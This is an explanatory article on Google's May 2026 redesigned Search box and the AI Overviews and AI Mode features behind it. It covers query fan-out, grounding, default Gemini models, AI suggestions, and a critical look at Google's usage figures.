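# Google's intelligent Search box of May 2026

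## What Google changed in May 2026

On 19 May 2026, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google announced a redesigned search box, which it calls the "intelligent Search box". The box grows to fit long questions, suggests fuller ones as the user types, and accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. The same day, Google extended a feature that lets people move from an AI-written summary in their search results into a conversation with an AI system without starting over. With both changes, Google aims to let people ask a question without first deciding whether it calls for ordinary search or AI.

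### The old box and the AI features around it

The box that Google replaced was a single line on a nearly empty homepage. An NPR report carried by the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2026) described it as the most popular way into the web for about two and a half decades. As the user typed a few words, autocomplete listed predictions of the full search under the line. Google then returned a results page, which for most of those years was a ranked list of links, with images, videos and maps added over time. The box accepted long questions but showed only part of them, and people got into the habit of typing keywords and fragments.

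Google added AI to its results page well before it redesigned the search box. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary with links that appears at the top of some results pages. Google first tested the idea in Search Labs, its programme for people willing to try unfinished features. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Search, announced the general release in the United States on 14 May 2024 in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024). Google shows an AI Overview automatically when its systems determine that one would be "especially helpful" (Google, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*), and many searches still return only links.

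AI Mode, which came ten months later, goes further by having an AI model write the whole answer and letting the user ask follow-up questions. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, published on 5 March 2025, presented it as an opt-in Labs experiment, open at first to subscribers of Google One AI Premium, a paid plan. Google said it was responding to "power users" who wanted AI answers for more of their searches. In Google's example, a user asks how a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat differ in tracking sleep, then asks what happens to heart rate during deep sleep. AI Mode produces each answer using query fan-out, a technique that runs several related searches at once.

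Google then launched AI Mode in the US on 20 May 2025, dropping the Labs sign-up and promising a new AI Mode tab in Search, according to its *AI in Search*. Some accounts give 1 May instead. PPC Land, an online advertising trade site, says the waiting list for American adults ended that day, but people still had to join the Labs experiment. According to PPC Land's timeline, AI Mode reached the United Kingdom on 28 July and more than 40 further countries and territories on 7 October, bringing the total to over 200.

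An AI Overview is one element of a results page, with the ordinary links below it, and Google decides whether to show it. AI Mode is a separate destination that users originally had to choose by pressing a button or opening a tab. *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was testing Search without that tab in November 2026. The two features can also give different answers and links for the same question, since Google may use different models and techniques for each. AI Mode's answers are all AI-written, except that it returns a set of web links when Google's systems have too little confidence in an AI answer.

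The name Gemini causes confusion because it refers both to Google's family of AI models, which write the answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to the Gemini app, a standalone assistant outside Search. Nick Fox, who runs search, maps, commerce and advertising at Google, explained the division between Search and the app in an interview with tipsheet.ai the day after the announcement. According to PPC Land's account of the interview, Fox ties Search to the web and the app to the user's own day and tasks. He also conceded that the two overlap and that Google accepts this. For example, the app will answer a factual question, and Search will help with a purchase. As a simple rule, the new box belongs to Search, and whatever a person types into it stays in Search.

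### The announcement of 19 May 2026

The fullest description of the new box is Google's *A new era for AI Search*, published on the day. The box expands as the user types, to make room for a detailed question. It also offers AI suggestions, which Google says go "beyond autocomplete" and help people formulate their questions. Autocomplete finishes a phrase the user has begun, while an AI suggestion is supposed to anticipate the user's intent and propose a fuller question. Google doesn't explain there how the system generates these suggestions.

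Besides text, the box now accepts images, files, videos and Chrome tabs, meaning web pages that the user already has open in Google's browser. A plus button holds the upload options. 9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) also describes a row of shortcuts under the text field. One opens AI Mode, "Talk" starts a spoken conversation with Search, and "Create" opens Google's image generator. Google said people would continue to get "a range of results" from Search, which suggests that the redesign changes how people enter a search but keeps the results page.

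A user who wants more than the AI Overview on the results page can tap "Show more" or type a follow-up, which is a question that can only be understood from the earlier question or its answer. The exchange then continues in AI Mode. Google promises that context carries over, so the user does not have to explain the subject again.

Google wrote that the new box was "starting to roll out" on 19 May in all countries and languages where AI Mode is available, but gave no date for the end of the rollout. It said the other change, the path into AI Mode, was already live worldwide that day on desktop and mobile.

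"Worldwide" was an overstatement, because France had neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode in May, so users there had no AI Overview to continue from on 19 May. *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire* (Boero, 2026), published by the French technology site Clubic, reported that both arrived in France on 22 July 2026. The new box was also unavailable there in May, but Google's wording on this was accurate, since it promised the box only where AI Mode existed. In June, Google's AI Mode help page still left France off its list of supported countries but included French among the supported languages, so French speakers in Belgium or Canada were eligible for the box two months before those in France.

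Google also announced four other changes to Search that day. Information agents, which monitor the web for changes and alert the user, were due in summer 2026, for paying subscribers first. Search would also generate interfaces to suit a question, such as charts and simulations, free for everyone that summer. Small custom "mini apps" for continuing tasks were due in the months after the announcement, for US subscribers first. The fourth change was to expand Personal Intelligence, an option that lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos, to nearly 200 countries and territories.

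### What was new and what had moved

Much of this existed already, some of it in almost the same spot on the screen. The path from AI Overview to AI Mode has the longest documented history. Li wrote in *Google Search adding seamless transition from AI Overviews to AI Mode*, another 9to5Google report, that an expanded AI Overview used to end with a shortcut labelled "Dive deeper in AI Mode". In October 2025 observers noticed Google testing a version in which "Show more" itself led to the follow-up feature. On 1 December Google confirmed a global test on mobile, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Tests Blending AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2025).

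*Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (Li, 2026) dates the general release to 27 January 2026. The release covered only mobile. Google's accompanying post, *Just ask anything*, told users they could ask a follow-up from an AI Overview and "jump into" a conversation with AI Mode. The May announcement repeats that sentence nearly word for word, replacing "jump into" with "flow into". The feature had therefore been on phones for almost four months when Google extended it to desktop in May.

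Uploads have a similar history. AI Mode began accepting questions about images in April 2025, according to PPC Land's timeline. The feature came to desktop browsers that summer, and Google promised in *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search* to add PDF uploads within weeks and other file types, including files from Google Drive, in the following months. Users had to go to AI Mode for these features until December, when Google put the upload button on its homepage. On 3 December, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Bar Adds Upload Image/File That Goes To AI Mode* (2025) showed a plus sign at the left of the ordinary Search bar. Adding an image or file there led to AI Mode, whereas earlier uploads had led to image search or the main results.

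*The Google Search homepage adds a ‘plus’ menu* (Li, 2025) reported that by 15 December the button was on every desktop device Li checked, even for people who had not signed in. A day later, Google was extending it from the United States to other countries with AI Mode, in English. A Google spokesperson told the news site Android Authority that the desktop Search bar itself now accepted pictures and PDFs, with AI Mode answering questions about them. Android Authority's *Google Search has a subtle new way to push you toward AI* (2025) said the button saved only one click for people who already used AI Mode this way, and complained that nothing on the button mentioned AI Mode until after the upload.

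Google's later *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* does not fit well with that statement. It lists the intelligent Search box as the milestone for 2026 because people can "now" ask detailed questions about images in Search and get an AI Mode response by tapping the plus icon. Desktop users could already do that in December 2025. The wider rollout was an advance, and the option to add several images at once may have been another, but the basic process was the same.

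Video and Chrome tabs are closer to being new, though both had forerunners. In May 2024, Reid promised Labs users that they would be able to search by video. In summer 2025, Google let some American testers point a phone camera at an object and talk to AI Mode about it. Around the same time, it announced an option in Chrome's address bar, "Ask Google about this page", for questions about whatever was on the screen. Neither 2025 feature let users attach a saved video or a tab to a search on the main page. The December plus menu offered only "Upload image" and "Upload file", so both inputs appear to be new to the homepage.

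The expanding field and the AI suggestions have the best claim to being new, though some users had already seen an expandable field in tests. Search Engine Roundtable, in its report on the launch, recalled seeing Google test variations of the box over the previous year, including an expandable one. Those tests reached an unknown share of users and were not a release, which came on 19 May.

### "The biggest upgrade in over 25 years"

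Google called these changes "the biggest upgrade to our Search box in over 25 years", which nearly means the biggest ever, since Google dates from 1998. Some journalists made stronger claims. Smith (2026), in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* for Semafor, called it the first redesign of the box in 25 years, and Search Engine Roundtable called it the box's first major update of any kind. Those claims are hard to reconcile with earlier changes. In 2025 alone, Google added an AI Mode shortcut to the box and replaced the magnifying glass with the plus button.

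Google's own wording is more careful and concerns only the box, and read that way the claim holds up fairly well. The 19 May release changed the shape of the field, the kind of suggestions it makes and the material it accepts all at once, and none of the 2025 changes did as much. The obvious rival is autocomplete, which dates from the 2000s and changed how nearly everyone types a search. Whether the new box is a "bigger" change than that depends on how size is measured, which Google didn't specify. NPR reported that the new box looks much like the old one until a long question makes it grow.

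The phrase is much weaker as a claim about what people can do with Search. Most of the abilities behind the box had arrived with AI Mode, which Google had already described in grander terms. Marini (2025), in *A closer look inside AI Mode*, an article on Google's own blog, wrote that AI Mode was the first time Search had rolled out a "completely redesigned interface". The larger change was under way before the box was redesigned, which fits what Fox told tipsheet.ai, that Search was turning from a product with AI features into "AI search through-and-through" and that the box "reflects that shift". The redesign brought tools that people previously had to look for into the one place where everybody starts.

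## How Search turns a question into an AI answer

The new box changed how people enter questions into Search, but AI Overviews and AI Mode already used the process that produces the AI answer. Google describes that process only in outline. Its systems interpret the question, generate related searches, and retrieve and rank web pages. A Gemini model then writes an answer from those pages, and Search adds links to the answer.

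Google explains the two main ideas in a guide for website owners, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. The first is grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation, in which Search retrieves web pages and the model then writes its answer from them. The second is query fan-out, which Google defines as "a set of concurrent, related queries generated by the model" to bring in more results for a question such as Google's example, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

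### From one question to several searches

The person asking the lawn question hasn't said whether they are willing to use chemicals, or whether they also want to stop the weeds coming back. Google lists three searches that fan-out might generate: one for the best lawn herbicides, one for ways to get rid of weeds without chemicals, and one for preventing weeds. The first two are alternative solutions, and the system can run both without guessing which the person would prefer. The third covers something the person didn't ask for but probably wants. None of the searches uses the word "fix", and the first adds the word "herbicides", which the person didn't need to think of.

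Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, described the mechanism on Google's podcast Search Off the Record (2026) on 1 May. In the transcript published by Search Engine Journal, he says Google can "fork" a query, retrieve results for several searches in parallel and bring them all back to the original question. As an example of when this helps most, the host, Martin Splitt, described someone who wants to know which physical effect makes water glow around radiation. They used to have to find the effect's name before they could search for it, but now they can describe it.

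Google has published less about how its systems interpret the question. Todorovic mentioned BERT and MUM, two language models that improved Google's ranking long before AI Overviews existed. Google now credits much of this work to Gemini. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), which relays a Google announcement from November, reports that Search had become better at handling questions with several parts, highly specific requests and "hard-to-understand typos", among other things. Interpretation and fan-out may be a single operation, since a list of searches can express what a question means. Google's guide doesn't separate them. Photos go through a similar fan-out, and earlier turns in a conversation also shape the searches.

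### From searches to pages

For each search, the core ranking systems pick out relevant, up-to-date pages from Google's index, its stored record of the web. To be eligible for an AI answer, a page must be in the index and qualify to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The website must also be included in Google's AI features, a setting that site owners control in Google's Search Console.

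Google says site owners don't need special files or markup. It says they also don't need to cut their pages into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. A long lawn care guide could therefore supply a paragraph on preventing weeds even if it had nothing useful on weedkillers.

For the lawn question, Search now has three sets of ranked results, or four if it also runs the question as typed. Google has explained very little about how Search combines them. Todorovic said only that an AI Overview combines "an interesting selection of these results". He didn't explain whether a page that does fairly well in all three searches ranks above a page that comes first in one. The choice would affect the advice, because an answer that drew mostly on the herbicide search would lean towards chemicals.

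AI Mode also uses sources other than web pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, and shopping data on billions of products. According to the guide for site owners, AI answers can include product listings and information about local businesses. The lawn answer might therefore show a weedkiller for sale or a nearby garden centre.

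### Writing the answer and attaching links

For an AI Overview, Todorovic said, the text the Gemini model works from includes titles, snippets and further context from the pages themselves. In the lawn example, the model might have passages on choosing a herbicide, pulling weeds by hand and keeping grass thick enough to crowd them out. It would condense these into a short list of options.

A language model can also answer without sources. Todorovic said that a question like "what is the capital of France?" doesn't really need a search, because the answer is in the model's "parametric memory", meaning what it retained from training. That memory can be out of date, and an answer drawn from it gives the reader no sources to check. Grounding helps with both problems, but the model can still draw on its memory, misread a page, or add something that none of the pages contains.

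Google tries to limit this through training. In its 2025 explainer, it said it was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs, to favour statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Google also acknowledged there that AI Mode might in rare cases confidently state something false.

The links don't necessarily show where each sentence came from. Google's guide says they lead to pages that "support the information in the response", but a page can support a claim without being its source. According to the 2025 explainer, the models in AI Mode find additional supporting pages while they are still generating the response, so retrieval and writing can overlap. If the model writes that mowing too short encourages weeds and then finds a page that agrees, the link gives the reader a place to check the claim, but the model might have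 taken the claim from somewhere else.

### How AI Overviews and AI Mode differ inside

Todorovic described an AI Overview as "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs". He called the underlying retrieval and ranking "old school", and the AI Overview is a separate feature that selects from the results and summarises them. For the lawn question, Search does much the same work as it would for someone who only wanted links, but it adds a few searches and the model writes a summary to go above the results.

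One reason to keep the AI separate is that it makes faults easier to fix. Todorovic leads the team behind SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, which was one of the first parts of Search to use machine learning directly. He said such models are like a "black box", so engineers find them easier to fix when each has one confined job. A SafeSearch model would estimate how explicit an image was and pass that estimate on, while the rest of Search stayed the same. Google added BERT and MUM in a similar way, as new signals for the existing ranking systems. An AI Overview fits this pattern fairly well. If the summary is wrong, engineers can at least ask whether the fault lies in the pages or in the layer that summarised them.

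AI Mode is less confined. It still uses Search, with its own fan-out, linked results and citations, but Todorovic said its infrastructure is new and that it has a "bigger platform" of its own. He didn't specify which parts are new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the episode. Todorovic knows Search well, but he runs SafeSearch and was speaking off the cuff, so his phrases are only a rough guide to the design.

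In the lawn example, the AI Overview might give a few lines on the main options. AI Mode, which Google said in 2025 used "more advanced models", might compare several herbicides and show prices.

### Which model writes the answers

As of early December 2026, the default model in AI Mode is Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported the change for all users on 12 November. The new model replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google had introduced alongside the new box and made the default for everyone on 19 May.

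Hydrogen is at least AI Mode's fifth default model in 20 months. According to PPC Land, AI Mode began in March 2025 with a custom version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to Gemini 2.5 that May. Google switched it to Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash five months later.

Google may have changed AI Mode's default model another time in between. Search Engine Journal reported in May that the default was Gemini 3.5 Flash. In August 2026, according to PPC Land, people who tested the model menu, including the search consultant Glenn Gabe, described the default for most users as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both reports could be right if Google made the change over the summer without announcing it, but PPC Land found no default named in Google's documentation. The question is mostly historical since the move to Hydrogen.

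Paying subscribers can choose from more models. In early November, Google gave subscribers to its Ultra plan access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model that it recommends for the "hardest problems". Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got access within about a week. On 3 December, Google began offering both groups a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, alongside Hydrogen, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026).

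It is less clear which model writes AI Overviews. Google made Gemini 3 their default in January 2026, and Southern reported that Hydrogen took over the hardest AI Overview questions in November. For the easier questions, Gemini 3 appears to be the last default that Google named publicly. AI Overviews may use more than one model in any case. Reid (2025), in *Google Search with Gemini 3*, described a system that sends the hardest questions to the most capable model and simpler ones to faster models. Under such a system, the lawn question might go to a different model from a question about how a foreign pension is taxed.

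Users can't easily tell which model they are getting. In November, Google removed the model's name from the top of AI Mode. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Rajan Patel, a vice president of engineering for Search, said Google removed the name intentionally but was considering how to bring back an indicator for people who choose a model. PPC Land complains that Google can replace the system that writes the answers and announce the change only in an executive's social media post.

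Todorovic said AI features go through the same process as other changes to Search, in which human raters compare the experimental version with the current one and senior staff then decide whether to launch it. Outsiders have a harder time judging Hydrogen's effect because it arrived two days into a core update, a broad change to Google's ranking systems. If the lawn answer improved that week, someone comparing it with an older copy couldn't tell whether the model was writing better or Search was finding better pages.

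### Why speed matters

An ordinary results page appears almost at once, so an AI answer has to be fast too. Fan-out would be too slow if Search ran the queries one after another. If each query took a fifth of a second, ten in a row would take two seconds, but ten in parallel would take little longer than the slowest one.

Writing the answer is harder to speed up this way, because a language model generates text piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. A good part of the wait therefore depends on the model's speed. This helps explain why Google has recently used its faster models as defaults and reserved the stronger ones for hard questions or paying subscribers.

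Google emphasises speed when describing these models. It promoted Gemini 3 Flash as offering Gemini 3's reasoning "at the speed you expect of Search". *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks. Google promised "fast help" even from Neon, which is meant for harder questions.

Choosing a fast model may now involve less of a sacrifice. Сизов (2026), in *Оновлення пошуку Google обіцяє кращі відповіді на найскладніші запитання*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported Google's figure that Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the company's previous fast model. Hydrogen also scored higher on a broad intelligence index than Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's more powerful models. The speed figure is for tasks in general, so it doesn't measure how long someone waits for an answer in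 Search.

Cost gives Google the same incentive. Google reported more than a billion monthly users of AI Mode in May 2026, according to PPC Land. At that scale, saving a little computing on each answer saves a great deal in total.

### How many searches, and from which index?

Google hasn't given a typical number of searches per question. Its lawn example lists three that fan-out "might include". Todorovic spoke of "a few" for an AI Overview, and Google wrote in 2025 of "a multitude of queries" for AI Mode. In April 2026, Google's Nick Fox put the number at tens, hundreds or even thousands for a single request, according to PPC Land.

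The page with the podcast transcript also gives an outside estimate of 8 to 12 for AI Mode, but it cites no primary source, so the figure remains uncertain. That range is below the low end of Fox's, but the two may describe different kinds of question. Planning a two-week trip, for example, gives the system far more to look up than finding a shop's opening hours.

The number of searches also changes with the model. Reid wrote that Gemini 3 allowed fan-out to run more searches than before. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) promised better discovery of links, and *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) described the upgrade as drawing on a wider range of websites. Any fixed figure would probably go out of date when Google changes the default model.

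If Fox's higher figures are right, Google has a strong reason to make each search AI Mode runs cheap and quick. This is relevant to a second dispute, over where AI Mode gets its pages. In May 2025, the search marketing agency DEJAN published experiments suggesting that AI Mode relies on FastSearch, an internal Google system revealed in US antitrust filings. According to PPC Land, FastSearch uses a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed and returns results faster than full Search, but of lower quality. Google hasn't confirmed that AI Mode uses it.

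If DEJAN is right, AI Mode doesn't always read the pages at the top of the ordinary results. A site could rank first for "best herbicides for lawns" and still be missing from the material used for the lawn answer, while a weaker page took its place. Different links in the AI answer and the ordinary results wouldn't alone prove this, because fan-out brings in pages that the original question would not have found. To test the idea, researchers would need to know which searches AI Mode ran and compare the pages it used with the full results for those searches.

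DEJAN's inference is plausible, but Google's public statements neither confirm it nor rule it out. The guide for site owners says that AI features use the "core Search ranking systems" to retrieve pages from the index, which sounds like full Search. But this description covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google might count a faster system built on its ranking signals as part of the core. Todorovic was more specific about AI Overviews, saying that their whole retrieval and ranking system was the old one, but he made no such statement about AI Mode.

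## Longer questions and AI suggestions

Google designed the new box to encourage users to ask fuller questions. It supports this design with figures on how people use AI Mode, but it gathered nearly all of them before the box existed.

### From predictions to suggestions

Autocomplete works mainly from other people's searches. As someone types, Google's systems look for common searches that match the letters so far. They also consider the language, the user's location, trending topics and the user's own past searches, according to Google's help page. *How Google autocomplete works in Search*, a 2018 Google post, gives the example of "san f", which brings up "san francisco weather" and "san fernando mission". If the user adds an "e", the San Francisco predictions disappear. Google estimated that autocomplete cuts typing by about 25%.

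Long searches are harder to predict because few people have typed the same words before. In 2020, Google explained that autocomplete may then predict only part of the search, using phrases that are common in other searches. For example, hardly anyone searches for "the name of the thing at the front" of a particular object, but many people search for "the front of a ship", so autocomplete can still suggest "of a ship".

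AI suggestions are meant to help people work out what to ask. Suppose someone wants a vegetarian lunch in Zurich. Using keywords, they would type "vegetarian lunch zurich". Autocomplete could save them some typing by suggesting that phrase after "vegetarian lu". But their full question might be "Where can four of us get a vegetarian lunch near Zurich main station on Saturday for under 30 francs each, with something a six-year-old will eat?"

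The keywords "vegetarian lunch zurich" give Search a diet, a meal and a city. The full question adds the size of the group, a day, a budget, a more exact location and a fussy child, and query fan-out can run searches for each of these. An AI suggestion might fall between the two in detail, such as "Which vegetarian restaurants in central Zurich serve a quick lunch for under 30 francs?" The user typed nothing about speed or price, and may or may not care about them.

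In 2018, Google said it called autocomplete's proposals "predictions" rather than "suggestions" because the feature was meant to complete the search a person already intended, "not to suggest new types of searches to be performed". In the May 2026 Search box, Google uses the word "suggestions" for a feature that does roughly what it had said autocomplete was not meant to do.

Google does not explain in the May announcement or on the autocomplete help page how the system generates AI suggestions, whether they draw on a user's history, or what it trains the system to aim for. The obvious method would be to have a Gemini model write questions based on the partly typed text. Google could also pick from long questions that people have already asked in AI Mode, or combine the two. A question taken from real searches was useful to at least one person, which may not be true of a generated one.

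It is also unclear which rules apply to AI suggestions. Autocomplete's policies bar predictions that take a position for or against a politician or that concern potentially hazardous health claims. AI suggestions probably need such rules more than autocomplete does, because a full question can contain an assumption more easily than a two-word phrase.

### The case for a bigger box

Google's reasoning is roughly that people have fuller questions in mind than the ones they type, because the search field is small and they have years of keyword habits. Google expects that if the box gives them more room and some help with the wording, they will ask the fuller question and get a better answer.

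People probably do have fuller questions in mind than the keywords they type. Google's main evidence is that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one, but some of the extra length comes from new kinds of request. Google's list of the top ten AI Mode topics begins with creative and content generation, and the sample request there is for five sarcastic sticky notes to a spouse, which few people would have put to a traditional search engine in any form.

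Searches in the old box are better evidence, and they were getting longer before Google introduced a bigger field. Datos, a company that tracks the web use of a large panel of desktop users, found that searches of six to nine words were still gaining share in the United States in early 2026. PPC Land's *AI still under 2% but growing* (2026) reports that six-word searches reached 6.3% of the total and seven-word searches 4.4%. PPC Land infers from the steady share of five-word searches that longer searches are adding to shorter ones without replacing them. That doesn't follow, because if some lengths gain share, others must lose it.

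This makes it harder to argue that the search field was keeping people from asking longer questions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, argued that the narrow line "subtly encouraged brevity", which is plausible. But people may have learned to type keywords mostly because keywords worked. As Search got better at answering long questions, they would have had more reason to ask them, whatever the width of the box.

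Google could separate these explanations by comparing people who had the new box with similar people who were still waiting for it. The three-times figure can't separate them, because it compares AI Mode with traditional search, and both existed before May. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, again said AI Mode searches were about three times the usual length (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). The ratio had hardly changed after five months of the new box, which could mean that the box had little effect or that both kinds of search grew longer together.

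A fuller question leads to a better answer only if the web has information about the added details and the system takes it into account. For the Zurich lunch, Search can probably find opening hours and prices. It is less likely to find out whether the child will eat the food, and it might ignore that condition without telling the user. Extra conditions can also rule out good options. A plain list might have included an excellent restaurant at 32 francs, which the family would have gladly paid. Google's usage figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

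### Do the suggestions steer people towards AI?

The main objection to AI suggestions is that they push people towards questions that suit an AI answer. Google came close to confirming this when a journalist asked whether users could opt out of the AI. According to TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026), a Google representative wrote back that the new system helps people formulate long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful".

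A charitable reading of Google's sentence is that people already have long questions and AI happens to answer them best. A more suspicious reader would conclude that Google has built a tool to produce more of the questions its AI handles well. Both could be true. VentureBeat described the feature as "essentially coaching" people towards detailed questions suited to AI Mode.

The harm would depend on the search. Someone who types "vegetarian lunch zurich" to get a map and a list of restaurants may accept a longer suggested question and find an AI Overview at the top of the page. If the summary is good, they lose very little. It would be worse if the suggestion changed what they were asking. A parent looking for recipes might type "vegetarian meals child", tap "Is a vegetarian diet safe for a six-year-old?" and end up reading about nutritional deficiencies.

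People can ignore the suggestions, although TechRadar noted that they can't opt out of the new box. According to VentureBeat, Reid, the head of Search, told reporters that results from the box "take you directly to main search rather than AI mode", so choosing a suggested question doesn't by itself start a conversation.

Suggestions that lead more people into AI Mode may cost Google money in the short term. Search revenue growth slowed for the second quarter in a row in the third quarter of 2026, and Southern (2026), in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*, reported that lower earnings from AI Mode were one of the reasons given. Competition from ChatGPT, which TechRadar saw as the reason for the redesign, is probably a stronger motive than short-term revenue.

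Measuring the steering would require Google to publish how often people accept a suggestion and whether accepted suggestions bring up AI answers more often than the searches people would otherwise have made. Broader trends are little help in measuring it. In Datos data reported by Search Engine Journal (2026), searches for information rose from 59.69% of US desktop searches in the second quarter of 2025 to 65.12% a year later, but on Google the share had already reached 64.55% in the first quarter of 2026, before the redesign.

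### What Google measured

The usage figures come from Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, a report published on 19 May 2026, the day the new box began to roll out. News stories and marketing blogs have repeated its main numbers many times, sometimes changing what they refer to. The original wording gives these bases:

| Google's figure | What it refers to | Where |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 billion monthly active users | People using AI Mode | Worldwide |
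| More than doubled every quarter since launch | AI Mode searches | US, under the report's general note |
| Three times as long | Average AI Mode search, compared with the average traditional search | US |
| Up more than 40% a month on average | Follow-ups within an AI Mode conversation | US |
| More than one in six | AI Mode searches that use voice, images or other non-text input | US |

The last figure is the one most often misquoted, partly because of Google. The report's version is safer to quote because it describes the behaviour of people who were already using AI Mode. Google's blog post summarising the report, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026), applied the figure to "searches in the U.S.", which sounds like all searches. PPC Land (2026) printed both versions in the same article, while Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals First AI Mode Usage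 Numbers After One Year* (2026) kept to AI Mode.

Google drew the figures from its internal data. For figures on particular words and topics, it used a random sample of searches from May 2025 to April 2026, taken from Google Trends, its tool for measuring interest in search topics. These results are relative, so the finding that planning questions grew 80% faster than AI Mode searches overall doesn't show how many there were. Outsiders can't check these results because Google doesn't publish Trends data for AI Mode. The report gives no exact dates for the other headline figures, but it came out too early for any of them to show the effect of the new box.

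If follow-ups grew by 40% every month, they would multiply by about 2.7 each quarter. Total AI Mode searches "more than doubled" each quarter, but that is only a minimum. Follow-ups may therefore have become a larger share of AI Mode searches, or they may only have grown at the same rate.

More recent data from the web analytics company Similarweb shows that conversations did get longer. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the average number of prompts per AI Mode session had more than doubled since January. This could mean that people found the answers useful and wanted to know more, or that the first answer missed the point. For example, if AI Mode recommended a restaurant that was closed on Saturdays, a user's complaint about it would also count as a follow-up.

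### A billion users and a fraction of a per cent

In March 2026, AI Mode accounted for 0.16% of desktop visits in the United States and 0.21% in the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to Datos data reported by PPC Land. At first, these shares seem too small for a product with a billion users.

Part of the answer is that Datos counted visits of every kind, including those to shops, email and video sites. The Optimisers (2026), a marketing agency, mistakenly presented AI Mode's 0.16% as a share of desktop searches. PPC Land's *Traditional search holds steady while query language evolves* put traditional search at roughly 10% of desktop activity in late 2025, and EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem* (2026) put it at 10.52% in the United States in the second quarter of 2026. AI Mode therefore had about one visit for every 60 to traditional search.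 That is still small, but about ten times the share The Optimisers reported.

Another difference is that Google counted people who used AI Mode at least once in a month, while Datos measured its share of searches. AI Mode could therefore have a billion monthly users and still handle only a small share of searches. In March, American Google users in the Datos panel averaged 102.5 searches each. If each had used AI Mode for one search, it would have reached 100% of them with about 1% of their searches.

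A daily figure would show how many people use AI Mode regularly. Google reported 75 million daily users for the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Calculating a ratio between that figure and the billion monthly users would be misleading, because the monthly figure came more than half a year later and usage was growing fast.

Datos's panel covers only desktop computers in the United States, the EU and the UK, while Google's figure of a billion is worldwide and includes phones. Rand Fishkin, whose company SparkToro produces the report with Datos, said the panel misses the two-thirds of searches that happen on mobile.

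But adding mobile browsers didn't raise AI Mode's measured share much. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) used Similarweb data for desktop and mobile browsers and found that only 0.34% of US Google searches led to AI Mode between January and April 2026. The data left out Google's mobile app, where AI Mode might be more popular, and may also have left out people who went straight to AI Mode without searching.

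Outside trackers seem to miss a great deal of AI Mode's use. *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (Drecksler, 2026), a news summary, cites another Similarweb figure, 279 million visits to AI Mode in May 2026, up from 126 million in June 2025. A billion monthly users must make at least a billion visits, so either Similarweb's figure covers only part of the world or much of the use happens in places it doesn't count, such as the Google app.

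The growth rates don't match either. Visits slightly more than doubled in those 11 months, while searches that doubled every quarter would have grown almost 13-fold. An increase in questions per visit could explain some of the gap, but it would have to be about sixfold to explain all of it.

### Do taps from an AI Overview count?

Some of the billion users may have reached AI Mode only by continuing from an AI Overview, without setting out to use it. Google doesn't define "user" in its report or specify whether the count includes people who arrive this way. It probably does, since they end up in an AI Mode conversation, and Google writes that shoppers often begin in traditional Search and then "click into AI Mode". It is less clear whether Google also counts people who only tap "Show more" without asking anything.

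The same question affects the growth in follow-ups. Google defines a follow-up as any later search in the same AI Mode conversation. Suppose someone searches for a vegetarian lunch in Zurich, reads the AI Overview and then asks, "Which of these are open on Saturday?" Google could count that as the first question in a new AI Mode conversation or as a follow-up to the original search. If Google counts it as a follow-up, the path from AI Overviews to AI Mode that opened on phones in January 2026 would have raised the number of follow-ups even if conversations had not become longer.

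AI Overviews have become a large source of AI Mode use. Goodwin reported that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data in October 2026, that its usage had risen 478%, and that AI Overviews were driving the increase. Descriptions of AI Mode's share as negligible are therefore out of date.

A 478% rise means that AI Mode use was a little under six times as high as before, not 20 times as high, as a comparison with SparkToro's 0.34% would suggest. If total searches held roughly steady, AI Mode's earlier share would have been about 1.2%. SparkToro's figure also comes from Similarweb, so Similarweb must have counted differently in the two cases or covered different parts of Search.

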